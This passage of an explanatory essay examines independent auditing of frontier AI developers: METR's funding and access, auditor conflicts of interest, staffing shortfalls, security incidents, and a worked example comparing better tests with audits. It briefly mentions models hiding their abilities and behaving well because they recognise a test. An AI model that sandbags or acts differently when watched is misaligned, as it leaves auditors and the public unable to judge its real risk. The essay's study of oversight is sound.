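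METR has fewer financial conflicts than most auditors. METR says it gets most of its funding from donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies apart from free computing credit, and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It has also published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. But developers can still revoke its access, and METR can't report on what it is no longer allowed to see.

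A company that expelled METR would attract attention, which gives METR some protection. Gradual changes, such as slower answers or fewer invitations to meetings, are harder to notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends standard contracts, a quick way to settle disputes about access, and a rule that auditors draw unfavorable conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason.

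Under the accord, companies will hire the auditors who judge them, which creates a more ordinary conflict of interest. An experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests that this matters. When factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and double-checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

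The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered alone. Double-checking would also be harder in AI, because a second inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney, but a second evaluator may reasonably disagree about whether a model's risk is "low."

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that lead auditors should own no shares in the companies they audit, and that staff should wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. In financial auditing, a firm's independence is often considered at risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. The paper acknowledges that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier companies to audit. It also urges the field to develop alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, and calls for progress by the end of 2026.

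### Too few experts and more ways in for attackers

METR's website lists 25 technical staff, but placing six people at each of the accord's six signers would take 36. For the November study, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team that small can investigate a few important questions well but can't monitor an entire company.

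Other organizations could do part of the work. Penetration testers already know how to check computer security, and an accounting firm can check whether a company followed its own approval process. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a lead auditor combine such specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. But few people outside the companies know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, and many of those people own shares in an AI developer. The paper suggests that they could disclose their shares and do narrow technical jobs, but not lead an audit.

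Each outsider with deep access also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole an access key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group got sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

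Anthropic partly addresses this problem by having METR's team use Anthropic laptops, so sensitive files can stay on the company's own systems. A more technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip where an auditor can run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have helped try this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Both methods do more to reduce the risk from stolen files than the risk that people will pass on what they remember.

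### Audits that reassure without testing

In November, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, responded to the accord by asking who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in strict qualifications, but the question is fair. An unqualified or friendly auditor could confirm that a company has a safety committee that met and that someone signed the form, without checking whether the model is dangerous. The public might then trust the company more without good reason.

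*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes to prevent this by letting auditors choose their own tests and criteria instead of only confirming the company's. It also recommends that audit reports include their assurance level, so that readers can distinguish a three-week check from a year of monitoring. That would help specialists, but most people would probably still hear only that the model had "passed an audit."

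Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anybody to verify or disprove, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring the danger. She concludes that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the investigators' competence as well as the companies' safety.

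The difference between checking a test and improving it can be large. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The company's test passes all safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. When a dangerous model fails, the company reports a pass 25% of the time. An audit eliminates this misreporting, while a better test passes only 10% of dangerous models.

| | Chance that a model with a reported pass is dangerous |
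|---|---|
| Original test, no audit | 10.6% |
| Original test, with an audit | 7.0% |
| Better test, no audit | 7.5% |
| Better test, with an audit | 2.4% |

With these invented numbers, a perfect audit of the original test still leaves a 7% chance of danger, because the auditor has only confirmed that the company ran a mediocre test honestly. Auditors can do better by designing their own tests but, like the companies, they don't know whether they have brought out the model's full ability, or whether a model that behaved well had recognized that it was being tested.

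Audits are most useful for questions with a definite answer, such as whether filters cover every user, whether the company tested the model it released, or whether it left out bad results. Wrong answers to such questions caused several of the failures in 2026, so auditing is worth doing even while the science is weak. For a claim such as "catastrophic risk is low," an auditor can report whether the company's argument convinced her, but other experts need to see the evidence to judge whether she was right.

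The companies' reasons for secrecy also limit Cotra's approach. She considers METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in fairly successful because a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can, even though METR didn't publish its prompts or code. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers of METR's November study from doing the same.
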